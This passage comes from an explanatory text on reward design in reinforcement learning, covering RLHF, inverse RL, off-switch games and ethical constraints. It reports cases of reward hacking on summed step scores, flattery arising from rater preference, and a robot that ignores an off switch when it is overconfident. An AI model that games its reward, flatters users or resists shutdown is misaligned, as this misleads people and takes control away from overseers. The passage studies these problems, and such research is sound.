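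How much damage this does depends on the task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that received a bonus for novelty with one trained to reach a specified goal. The novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, but the television reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent. Much of the harm was therefore wasted time.

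An old remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting instead of for predicting badly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) takes this approach and describes the general problem as still open. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains another network to estimate how much error would remain after unlimited practice, and subtracts that estimate from the current error. If the static always produces an error of 5, the reward is 5 − 5 = 0. If an unexplored corridor has the same error but practice could reduce it to zero, the reward is 5 − 0 = 5. In the paper's test world, ordinary curiosity led to about three times as much prediction error as random exploration (7.11 against 2.35), and the new method beat ordinary curiosity in speed and final accuracy. The test world was a small grid built to contain both learnable and unlearnable events, so the result shows that the method can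 tell them apart but not that it helps with a practical task.

### Mistakes made while learning

So far, slow learning has only meant more computing, but once an agent acts among people, every failed attempt can also hurt someone. In simulation, Randløv's agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance a bicycle, learning only from the penalty for falling. On a street, a method that needed 50 falls instead of 500 would be better for ethical as well as practical reasons.

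A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because an agent has to crash before it can learn about the penalty. Exploration adds to the danger. If a car makes ten decisions a second and follows the common rule of acting randomly one time in ten, it will do something random about once a second. The shaping theorem doesn't help either. It concerns which policy is best after training, and two agents can reach the same policy after very different numbers of accidents.

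As with self-driving cars, the usual solution is to train the agent in simulation, but it makes new mistakes wherever the real environment differs. Randløv's simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, unlike a real bicycle's, to simplify the equations. One precaution is to vary the simulation so that the agent can't rely on its details. OpenAI's early Dota bot beat other bots but didn't beat humans until OpenAI randomised properties such as the characters' speed and health during training. The company's robotics team used similar randomisation to move policies from simulation to physical robots.

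Demonstrations can remove many of the early mistakes. In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal observes that people rarely learn a task from nothing, and uses demonstrations to set an agent's initial value estimates before it practises. By Wiewiora's result, this is closely related to shaping. Designers can also turn demonstrations into a potential, which lets the agent follow a human example at first without penalising it for later finding something better. They can reduce the human effort needed by asking people to compare behaviours instead of scoring them, or by reusing existing moral annotations.

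A more direct protection is to limit what the agent may try. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which written rules determine which actions are allowed in each situation. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. The agent can therefore explore from the start without breaking a rule, but the protection is only as good as the rules. If they don't mention cyclists, for example, the agent will have to learn about cyclists by trial and error.

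Varys and colleagues instead change the goal on purpose to account for unwritten social norms. The agent may break a norm, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a number between 0 and 1 that scales down the rewards it earns. In one example, the agent could reach a goal worth 100 points by cutting across a lawn. If its reputation took four steps to recover, the shortcut returned about 86 points. If recovery took five steps, it returned about 15, because the agent reached the goal before its reputation had recovered.

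### Rewarding language models for brevity and for steps

Training language models to solve problems by writing out their reasoning raises the same difficulties. Developers often reward such a model only if its final answer is correct, which is a sparse reward, and every attempt takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. Some developers have therefore added rewards for short reasoning, and others for correct intermediate steps.

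The Chinese model Kimi k1.5 (2025) gave much longer answers as its training progressed. To counter this, its developers generated several answers to each question and added a length reward, which ran from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer could lose points for being long but couldn't gain any for being short, since otherwise the model could have earned reward by giving up quickly. Because the penalty could slow learning early in training, the developers only switched it on later.

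*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) gives no reward for a wrong answer and a smaller reward for a correct answer if it is longer than other correct answers to the same question. The trained models wrote substantially less with little loss of accuracy. But this kind of reward can still reduce accuracy, even though a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose long reasoning is right 95% of the time and earns 0.7 when it is, while short reasoning is right 85% of the time and earns 0.9. The average rewards are 0.67 and 0.77, so training favours the less accurate method. Unlike potentials, length penalties don't cancel out. They make brevity part of the goal, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

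Rewards for intermediate steps usually come from a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. If training adds these scores up, a model can raise its total by writing more high-scoring steps, even if they bring it no closer to an answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training on the sum of the scores collapsed almost immediately. When they judged the reasoning by its weakest remaining step instead, padding no longer raised the reward, and the model matched one trained on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Some reward hacking remained, which they reduced by also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

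## Learning what people want from their choices

Up to now, someone has had to write the reward down. But people can often do a task well, or recognise when someone else has done it well, without being able to write a formula for doing it well. A system can instead try to infer the reward by watching what people do, asking them which of two attempts is better, or checking with them before it acts.

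### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. The inferred reward can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. For example, a system that has worked out why a driver slows down near schools can also slow down near schools in a town the driver never visited.

However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter drives home along the river every evening, although the motorway is just as quick. She may like the view, dislike lorries or want to pass her mother's house, and her trips fit all of these. They even fit a reward of 0 for everything, since every route is then equally good. The potential-based bonuses described earlier never change which policy is best, so nobody can tell from the best policy whether the reward contains one. Her trips also don't show how she ranks the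 routes she never takes, which matters if the river road closes.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the all-zero reward, but it is a convention and adds no information about the commuter. More varied observations do add information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that the ambiguity can be resolved by watching someone pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Their proof assumes a particular model of choice, in which people are more likely to take better actions but always act with some randomness.

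### When the person makes mistakes

Every method of this kind needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Usually, the assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. But real mistakes follow patterns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume a constant discount factor, while a large body of research suggests that people give extra weight to the immediate future. Under the standard assumption, a smoker who wants to quit but lights a cigarette every morning would look like someone who wants to smoke. The paper cites experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model improved, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever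 have a model without errors.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. For example, a chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or want nothing in particular and move out of habit. Watching more games doesn't help, because all three explanations can predict the same moves.

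Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. One very simple explanation is that the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do, and always takes the largest immediate reward. Another is that the reward is always 0 and the person's actions don't depend on it. Both are simpler than a realistic account of someone's goals and weaknesses. An account in which the person has exactly the opposite goals and systematically acts against them is about as simple as the realistic one. To choose between these explanations, a designer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and observation can't supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, which is why spectators agree that the chess player is trying to win.

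Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are never establish how they ought to be. This gap would remain even if an AI could infer perfectly from people's behaviour what they want. Suppose most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit and few stop for pedestrians. The reward that best explains their driving favours speeding, although many of them would agree that they ought to slow down. People's habits are only weak evidence of their ethics, so a designer who wants a careful car would do better to ask people what they think of the driving than to copy it.

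### Choosing the better of two attempts

Asking for a judgement also helps when nobody can demonstrate the task. A person who couldn't steer a robot through a backflip can still say which of two attempts looks more like one. Scores out of ten are hard to give consistently, so researchers usually ask for comparisons. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each attempt a number, to predict the answers. The standard link between the numbers and the answers is the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952:

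P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards the model gives to the two attempts. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If they are 4 and 1, it is about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

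Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, this error is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a less expected choice changes the rewards more.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this could work with modern neural networks. Three processes ran at once: the agent practised, using the reward model's output as its reward; people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour; and the reward model was updated to fit all the comparisons so far. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

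With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. In the driving game Enduro, the agents did better with human judgements than the standard algorithm did with the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking and so unintentionally shaped the reward.

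The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. When people compared new clips during training, they could see what the agent was now doing and correct it.

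### From clips to chatbots

Developers of language models adapted this method, which they call *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A typical version goes as follows:

1. Take a model that already writes passable answers, and have it write two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. Ask people which answer is better.
3. Train a reward model on their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.
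4. Let the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = R − β log(p / p₀)

R is the reward model's score for an answer, p is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer, and p₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it. The penalty subtracted from R is β ln(p/p₀), where β sets its strength. Suppose β is 0.2. An answer that scores 3.0 but has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.6, leaving 2.4. An answer that scores 2.7 and has become only twice as likely loses about 0.14, leaving 2.56, so training favours the second answer. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, and its scores are less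 reliable for very different ones. If training pushes the scores too high, the answers can get worse.

Christiano and colleagues did not need such a penalty because their agents started out acting randomly, and that behaviour was not worth preserving. People now usually compare whole answers instead of two-second clips, and developers get many of the comparisons from other AI models. Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and many also use automatic checks for mathematics and programming.

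### Raters reward flattery

A comparison records what a person preferred, which may not be what was good for them. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by praising a poor business plan or giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Training on comparisons can produce sycophancy even if raters only slightly prefer answers that agree with them.

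Suppose (the figures are invented) that raters prefer an agreeable answer to an equally accurate blunt one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing then adds log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, to an answer's score. Suppose also that the raters can't easily check the facts, so they prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one only 55% of the time, which means correctness adds 0.20. If the two effects add up, an agreeable wrong answer scores higher than a blunt correct one. Training pushes the language model towards higher scores, so without the drift penalty it would end up flattering people whenever it could, not just 60% of the time.

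In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. More such ratings wouldn't have solved the problem, because the reward model would have learned users' taste for praise more precisely. Developers can instead use raters who have the time and expertise to check an answer, or test separately whether a model changes correct answers under pressure.

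### Treating means as ends

People also value things for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her choice alone doesn't show why. If she prefers the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and is thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

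In the terms used earlier, an end has a high reward, while a means has a high *value*. A learned reward that mixes the two can go badly wrong even if the mixture is slight. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states:

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The agent can stay or try to leave, which works with a small probability ε |
| Means | −1 | The agent can stay or move on to the end |
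| End | M, a large number | The agent goes back to the common state |

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the highest possible rate.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that being at the means earns 5 instead of −1. Moving on earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Even a learned reward of 1 for the means would have caused this.

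The paper measures the mixture by a number β (unrelated to the drift penalty). Apart from scale and a constant, the learned reward is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With the figures above, a β of 0.03 is enough to trap the agent. The paper's first theorem extends this to any fixed minimum β above zero, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that β, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns a true average of −1.

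Their second theorem shows how ordinary training on comparisons can produce such a reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each step partly by the value of the state it leads to. The Bradley-Terry method treats their answers as if they depended only on immediate reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which means that β is 1. If people compare longer clips, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value. The value function would be harmless as a potential, but when it is learned as the reward itself, nothing subtracts what the agent earns by staying in a state that is only a means to its goal.

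Something similar happened in a 2018 study using the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave it points for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns from therapists' choices between transcripts. It might receive a reward whenever a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for one minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the AI could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

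The theorems about the trap cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of β is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect trouble mainly where the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat, as in therapy and any other work that finishes when it succeeds.

### A machine that asks

In all the methods so far, the system treats its learned reward as correct once it starts optimising. In an *assistance game*, it remains uncertain about the reward as it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn and sometimes to ask questions.

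Suppose a household robot finds a pile of old papers and estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish. Throwing out rubbish is worth 10, throwing out papers the owner needs is worth −20, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot throws the papers out without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks first, and the owner always answers correctly, it throws the papers out only when they are rubbish, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Asking is therefore better as long as interrupting the owner reduces the value by less than 6.

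*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. It proves that a robot never does better by disabling its off switch if the person is rational and the robot's goal is to give the person what they want. If the robot is also unsure whether its plan is good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone, because being switched off is evidence that the plan was bad.

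Both conditions can fail. The table shows what happens to the robot with the papers as it becomes more certain, and when the owner gives the wrong answer one time in twenty.

| Robot's belief that the papers are rubbish | Acts without asking | Asks an owner who is always right | Asks an owner who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

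At 99%, the robot expects to do better by ignoring an owner who sometimes makes mistakes. This can be the right outcome. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

The main objection concerns the last row. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the robot has a reason to obey only if its programmers have correctly described the possible rewards and how likely each one is. If they forget that old papers can matter, the robot is 100% certain that the papers are rubbish and treats the owner's "stop" as a mistake. An off switch is most needed when the programmers have made an error, but the same error may make the robot ignore the switch. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified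 part of the program works. This is a strong objection, because writing down every reward a person might have is at least as hard as writing down the right one.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even when an AI has correct beliefs and the human is rational, asking the human isn't always best. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

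| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can at worst fail harmlessly.

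One remedy is for the assistant to explain what it knows to the user. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the user without any loss. But if it can pass on only part of this, the optimal assistant may defer less often than if it explained nothing. Giving the user more information can also reduce how often it defers. An AI system that has read a million documents can't pass on everything, so this remedy becomes less practical as systems become more capable.

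Assistance games are also very hard to compute, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that can be solved quickly, and illustrates it with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in A and the person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is working alone reasons that a builder of A would always do this and a builder of B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, so it carries on building B. Whenever its initial belief in A is below a third, the person cannot stop it from building B by where they put the next block.

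The robot can solve this by assuming that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have shown that by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in this class of games, one round of such reasoning is enough for the best joint strategy. This requires each goal to have its own move that reveals it, which is harder to arrange for most requests to an assistant than for blocks.

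### Learning several people's values

A further difficulty is that people who share a robot may want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that people may then have a reason to mislead the robot. If it maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, someone can shift the result in their favour by exaggerating a preference. People are less tempted to do this if they must choose something worse for themselves while demonstrating their preferences, and Fickinger and colleagues study how far this keeps them honest.

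A system has to learn each person's values before anyone can combine them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides this learning into two tasks. The system first learns what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons such as "this route is more sustainable than that one". It assumes that everyone shares these meanings. It then infers from each person's behaviour how much weight they give to each value.

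In their example, a short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver takes the motorway despite its lower efficiency score, so anyone who inferred from this trip that the driver puts sustainability first would be wrong.

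Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters balance professional caution against saving as many people as possible, and the method recovered each firefighter's weights to within 0.002. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights reproduced every driver's routes, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. They might lead to different routes if the network gained a road that was fast but used a lot of fuel.

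Both tests used simulated individuals rather than people. These individuals followed their weights exactly, and the method worked from their complete policies instead of a sample of trips. The method needed 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons to learn what each value meant, and each comparison included an exact figure for how much better one option was. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could give ratings on a scale instead. They also accept that the method doesn't suit societies whose members disagree about what a value such as fairness means.

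## Putting ethical limits and task success into one objective

Suppose a robot's designers have agreed on what counts as an ethical violation and can detect one. They still have to decide how violations count against success at the robot's job, because breaking a rule is sometimes the quickest way to do the job.

Suppose a robot is fetching medicine for a patient. If it queues and pays, its task return is 6 and it commits no violations. If it takes the medicine without queueing or paying, it saves time and money, so its task return is 10, but it commits one violation. Because stealing has the higher task return, a robot trained only on that return learns to steal.

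### Keeping the scores separate

In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives several rewards after each step instead of one. The medicine robot could have one reward for the task and another for ethics, with −1 for each violation. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this approach because it makes the trade-offs between values explicit.

With two scores, there may be no policy that is best on both, as when stealing scores higher on the task but paying scores higher on ethics. If a third policy returned 5 and also involved a theft, the designers could discard it without taking any ethical position, because paying is better on both scores. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that cannot be discarded this way, because no other policy is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

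To choose between the remaining options, designers need a rule for combining the scores, and the simplest is a weighted sum. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, imagine a car passenger with a bad back and little money, who weights speed at 0.1, saving money at 0.5 and comfort at 0.4. As the car approaches a speed bump, braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on these objectives, in that order, while accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sum is 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car brakes.

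Some policies on the Pareto front never score highest under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the medicine robot could also take the medicine and come back to pay when the queue is shorter, which earns a return of 7 and counts as half a violation. This scores higher than paying at once only if the penalty for a full violation is below 2 points, and higher than stealing only if the penalty is above 6. No weight meets both conditions, so a designer who prefers this compromise needs a different way of combining the scores.

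### How large a penalty is enough

With a penalty of w points per violation, the robot maximises

task return − w × violations

Paying for the medicine is worth 6 and stealing it is worth 10 − w, where w is the penalty for theft. The robot therefore pays if w is above 4, so a penalty of 5 is enough. But if the medicine becomes more expensive and the task return from theft rises to 12, stealing is worth 12 − 5 = 7, and the robot steals. The designers now need a penalty above 6, even though their view of theft hasn't changed.

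Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to calculate a sufficient weight. They divide the ethical reward into a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy actions, so that an agent can't make up for broken norms by collecting bonuses. They call a policy ethical if no other policy has a smaller expected penalty or a larger expected bonus. They aim to find the ethical policy with the highest task return.

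Their algorithm finds every policy that is best for some value of the weight, picks out the ethical ones, and works out how large the weight must be for these to beat the rest. They demonstrate it on a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent gets 20 points at its destination and −1 on every other step. Its ethical reward is 10 for putting the rubbish in a bin and −10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies are each best for some weight:

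| What the agent does | Task return | Penalty | Bonus | Best if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish away regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

With a weight of 0.71, using the bin is worth 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.29, just above 2.27. An agent trained on this combined reward learned to use the bin.

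Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists if the environment is finite and has at least one ethical policy. An unethical policy earns less ethical reward than an ethical one, so raising the weight eventually gives it a lower total reward too. Only finitely many deterministic policies need to be ruled out, so the largest weight that any of them requires is enough for all.

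The proof assumes that ethical behaviour is possible, which isn't always true. For example, if the robot could help an injured stranger only by taking bandages it can't pay for, the policy with the largest bonus wouldn't be the one with the smallest penalty. No policy would then count as ethical, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The guarantee also covers only an agent that has finished learning and found the best policy, so it doesn't rule out thefts during training.

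The larger practical problem is that the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. By the time it has found the weight, it has also found the policy the designers want, so the training that follows only finds the same policy again. The method would save more work if a weight calculated in a small model also worked in a larger environment, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

The weight may also have to be very large. If a policy gains 4 points by taking a one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation, the penalty must exceed 4 / 0.001 = 4,000 to rule it out. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose the smallest sufficient weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. This leaves almost no margin. In the rubbish game, a weight of 0.71 would no longer be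 enough if the task return for not using the bin rose by 0.03.

Even an enormous penalty may not be reliable. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues that if the task reward has no upper limit, the agent may still find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. Even when rewards are limited, an agent's estimates are never exact, and a large penalty magnifies the errors. With a penalty of a million points, misjudging the risk of a violation by one in 100,000 changes the estimated total by 10 points, more than the robot gets for paying.

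Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the task reward by zero after a violation. This would turn a loss of 3 points into 0, so an agent that expected a loss would gain by breaking a rule, and a second violation would bring no further penalty. The reputation system of Varys and colleagues scales down rewards after a violation but increases losses instead of shrinking them. At a reputation of zero, a loss of 1 point becomes a loss of 2.

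### Ethics first, task second

Designers can avoid choosing a penalty by giving ethics strict priority. The agent learns to estimate how many violations and how much task return to expect from each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected task return. Researchers call this *lexicographic* selection because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

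In Alcaraz's example, a taxi sees a customer near a parking spot in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping in the road earns 100 points and driving to the parking spot at 70 km/h earns 80, but both are illegal. Driving there at 50 km/h earns 60 and at 30 km/h earns 40, both legal. The taxi discards the two illegal actions and drives to the spot at 50 km/h.

By the same rule, the medicine robot pays for the medicine whether stealing it is worth 10, 12 or a million, because it compares task returns only between options with the same number of violations. The designers don't need to recalculate anything when these values change.

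The task can also be one of several values in a longer ranking. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which an agent maximises its highest-ranked value, then the next, and so on. The agent's task counts as the "value of achievement", which cannot be ranked first but could still outrank some of the ethical values.

Strict priority works badly when every option carries some risk. Suppose the robot can go to a nearby pharmacy, with a task return of 6 and a 0.0011 chance of knocking someone over on the way, or to a distant one, with a return of 1 and a 0.0010 chance. It will always choose the distant pharmacy, giving up 5 points per trip to prevent one accident per 10,000 trips. This treats an accident as worse than losing 50,000 points, which few people would accept if the accident were a bruised shin. If staying at home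 carries no risk, the robot will never fetch the medicine unless the designers also count leaving the patient without it as a violation.

Errors in the agent's estimates can cause the same problem. If two actions are equally safe but the agent is still learning and estimates 0.998 violations for one and 0.999 for the other, it discards the second, however useful it is. Alcaraz therefore adds a margin of tolerance. Suppose action A has no expected violations and returns 10, B has 0.2 and returns 15, and C has 1 and returns 20. With a margin of 0.3, the agent keeps A and B and chooses B. But the margin applies separately to each decision, so over ten decisions the agent could accept up to three more expected violations than necessary. The designers also have to choose a number again, this time for how much wrongdoing to tolerate.

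### A budget for violations

*Constrained reinforcement learning* makes that number an explicit limit. The agent maximises its expected task return, subject to a budget d for expected violations. To train such an agent, researchers often turn the problem into its *Lagrangian* form:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: E[task return] − λ(E[violations] − d)

E means the expected value, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per violation. For any fixed λ, this is the same as the weighted sum with that penalty. Here, however, training raises λ while the agent is over the limit on violations and lowers it while the agent is under, so the designers only have to choose the limit.

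Suppose the medicine robot has a budget of 0.1 expected violations and steals with probability p. Its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected number of violations is p, so it does best within the budget by stealing one time in ten. Its expected return is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4.

The Lagrangian shows where the price settles. With these figures it is

6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1)

If λ is below 4, the robot does best by always stealing, which exceeds the budget and raises λ. If λ is above 4, it does best by always paying, which lowers λ. These effects balance at λ = 4, the same threshold as for a fixed penalty. There, every mixture of paying and stealing is worth 6.4, and in practice the robot may alternate between long periods of each. A fixed penalty of 5 fails if theft becomes worth 12, but here λ rises to 6 and the robot stays within the budget, still stealing one time in ten, for an average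 return of 6.6.

Few people would call this robot honest, because it still steals the medicine on one trip in ten. The budget only limits average violations over many trips. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery truck that serves two clients. If the truck delivers only to client A one day and only to client B the next, it treats them equally on average, but each day one client gets nothing. Applying the budget of 0.1 to every trip would stop the medicine robot from stealing, because one theft already exceeds it. Deschamps and colleagues also point out that policies that choose at random can be ethically questionable, or impossible to use, where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment.

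A limit above zero makes more sense for accidents than for deliberate acts. Neither route could meet a limit of zero expected collisions, but a limit of 0.002 per trip would let the robot use the nearby pharmacy, which strict priority ruled out. The designers could set separate limits of zero for theft and 0.002 for collisions. Agents that play text adventures can have the same kind of limits.

### Rules written in logic

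All of these methods need a way to recognise violations. A camera and a payment terminal can record that the robot left the shop with a box and that no payment went through, but not that this was theft. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, provides a way to derive the violation from these facts. A *constitutive norm* defines what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an item without paying for it counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. A *regulative norm* then forbids stealing.

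Many rules also concern the order of events. Designers can't check "pay before you leave" by looking only at the robot's latest step, so they use *temporal logic*, which can express "before", "until" and "always". *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), named after a science-fiction device that keeps robots obedient, uses rules that can refer to features of the world the learning agent doesn't use itself. An authority could therefore write rules without knowing how the agent represents its surroundings. The paper shows that, under general conditions, the agent can still learn to follow such rules as far as possible.

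Once designers have written the rules, they can block forbidden actions or penalise them. Blocking protects people from the start of training, but Alcaraz describes two weaknesses. A legal action can make a later violation unavoidable, as when the robot spends all its money on a taxi to the pharmacy. And if every available action is illegal, an agent that has never learned about violations has no basis for choosing the least bad one.

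Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, block actions during learning in a way that takes the future into account. They give the example of a home-care robot that should work quickly but also respect its client's habits: breakfast usually follows the shower, and medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. They argue that writing a reward to strike this balance is full of pitfalls, so they use the reward only for the task and state the norms as rules with probabilities. One such rule is "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering the hazard". Their algorithm works as follows:

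1. Start with any policy that satisfies the rule.
2. In each situation, calculate how likely the agent is to satisfy the rule if it takes each action and then follows the current policy.
3. Remove the actions for which this probability is too low.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected return, if that is an improvement.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

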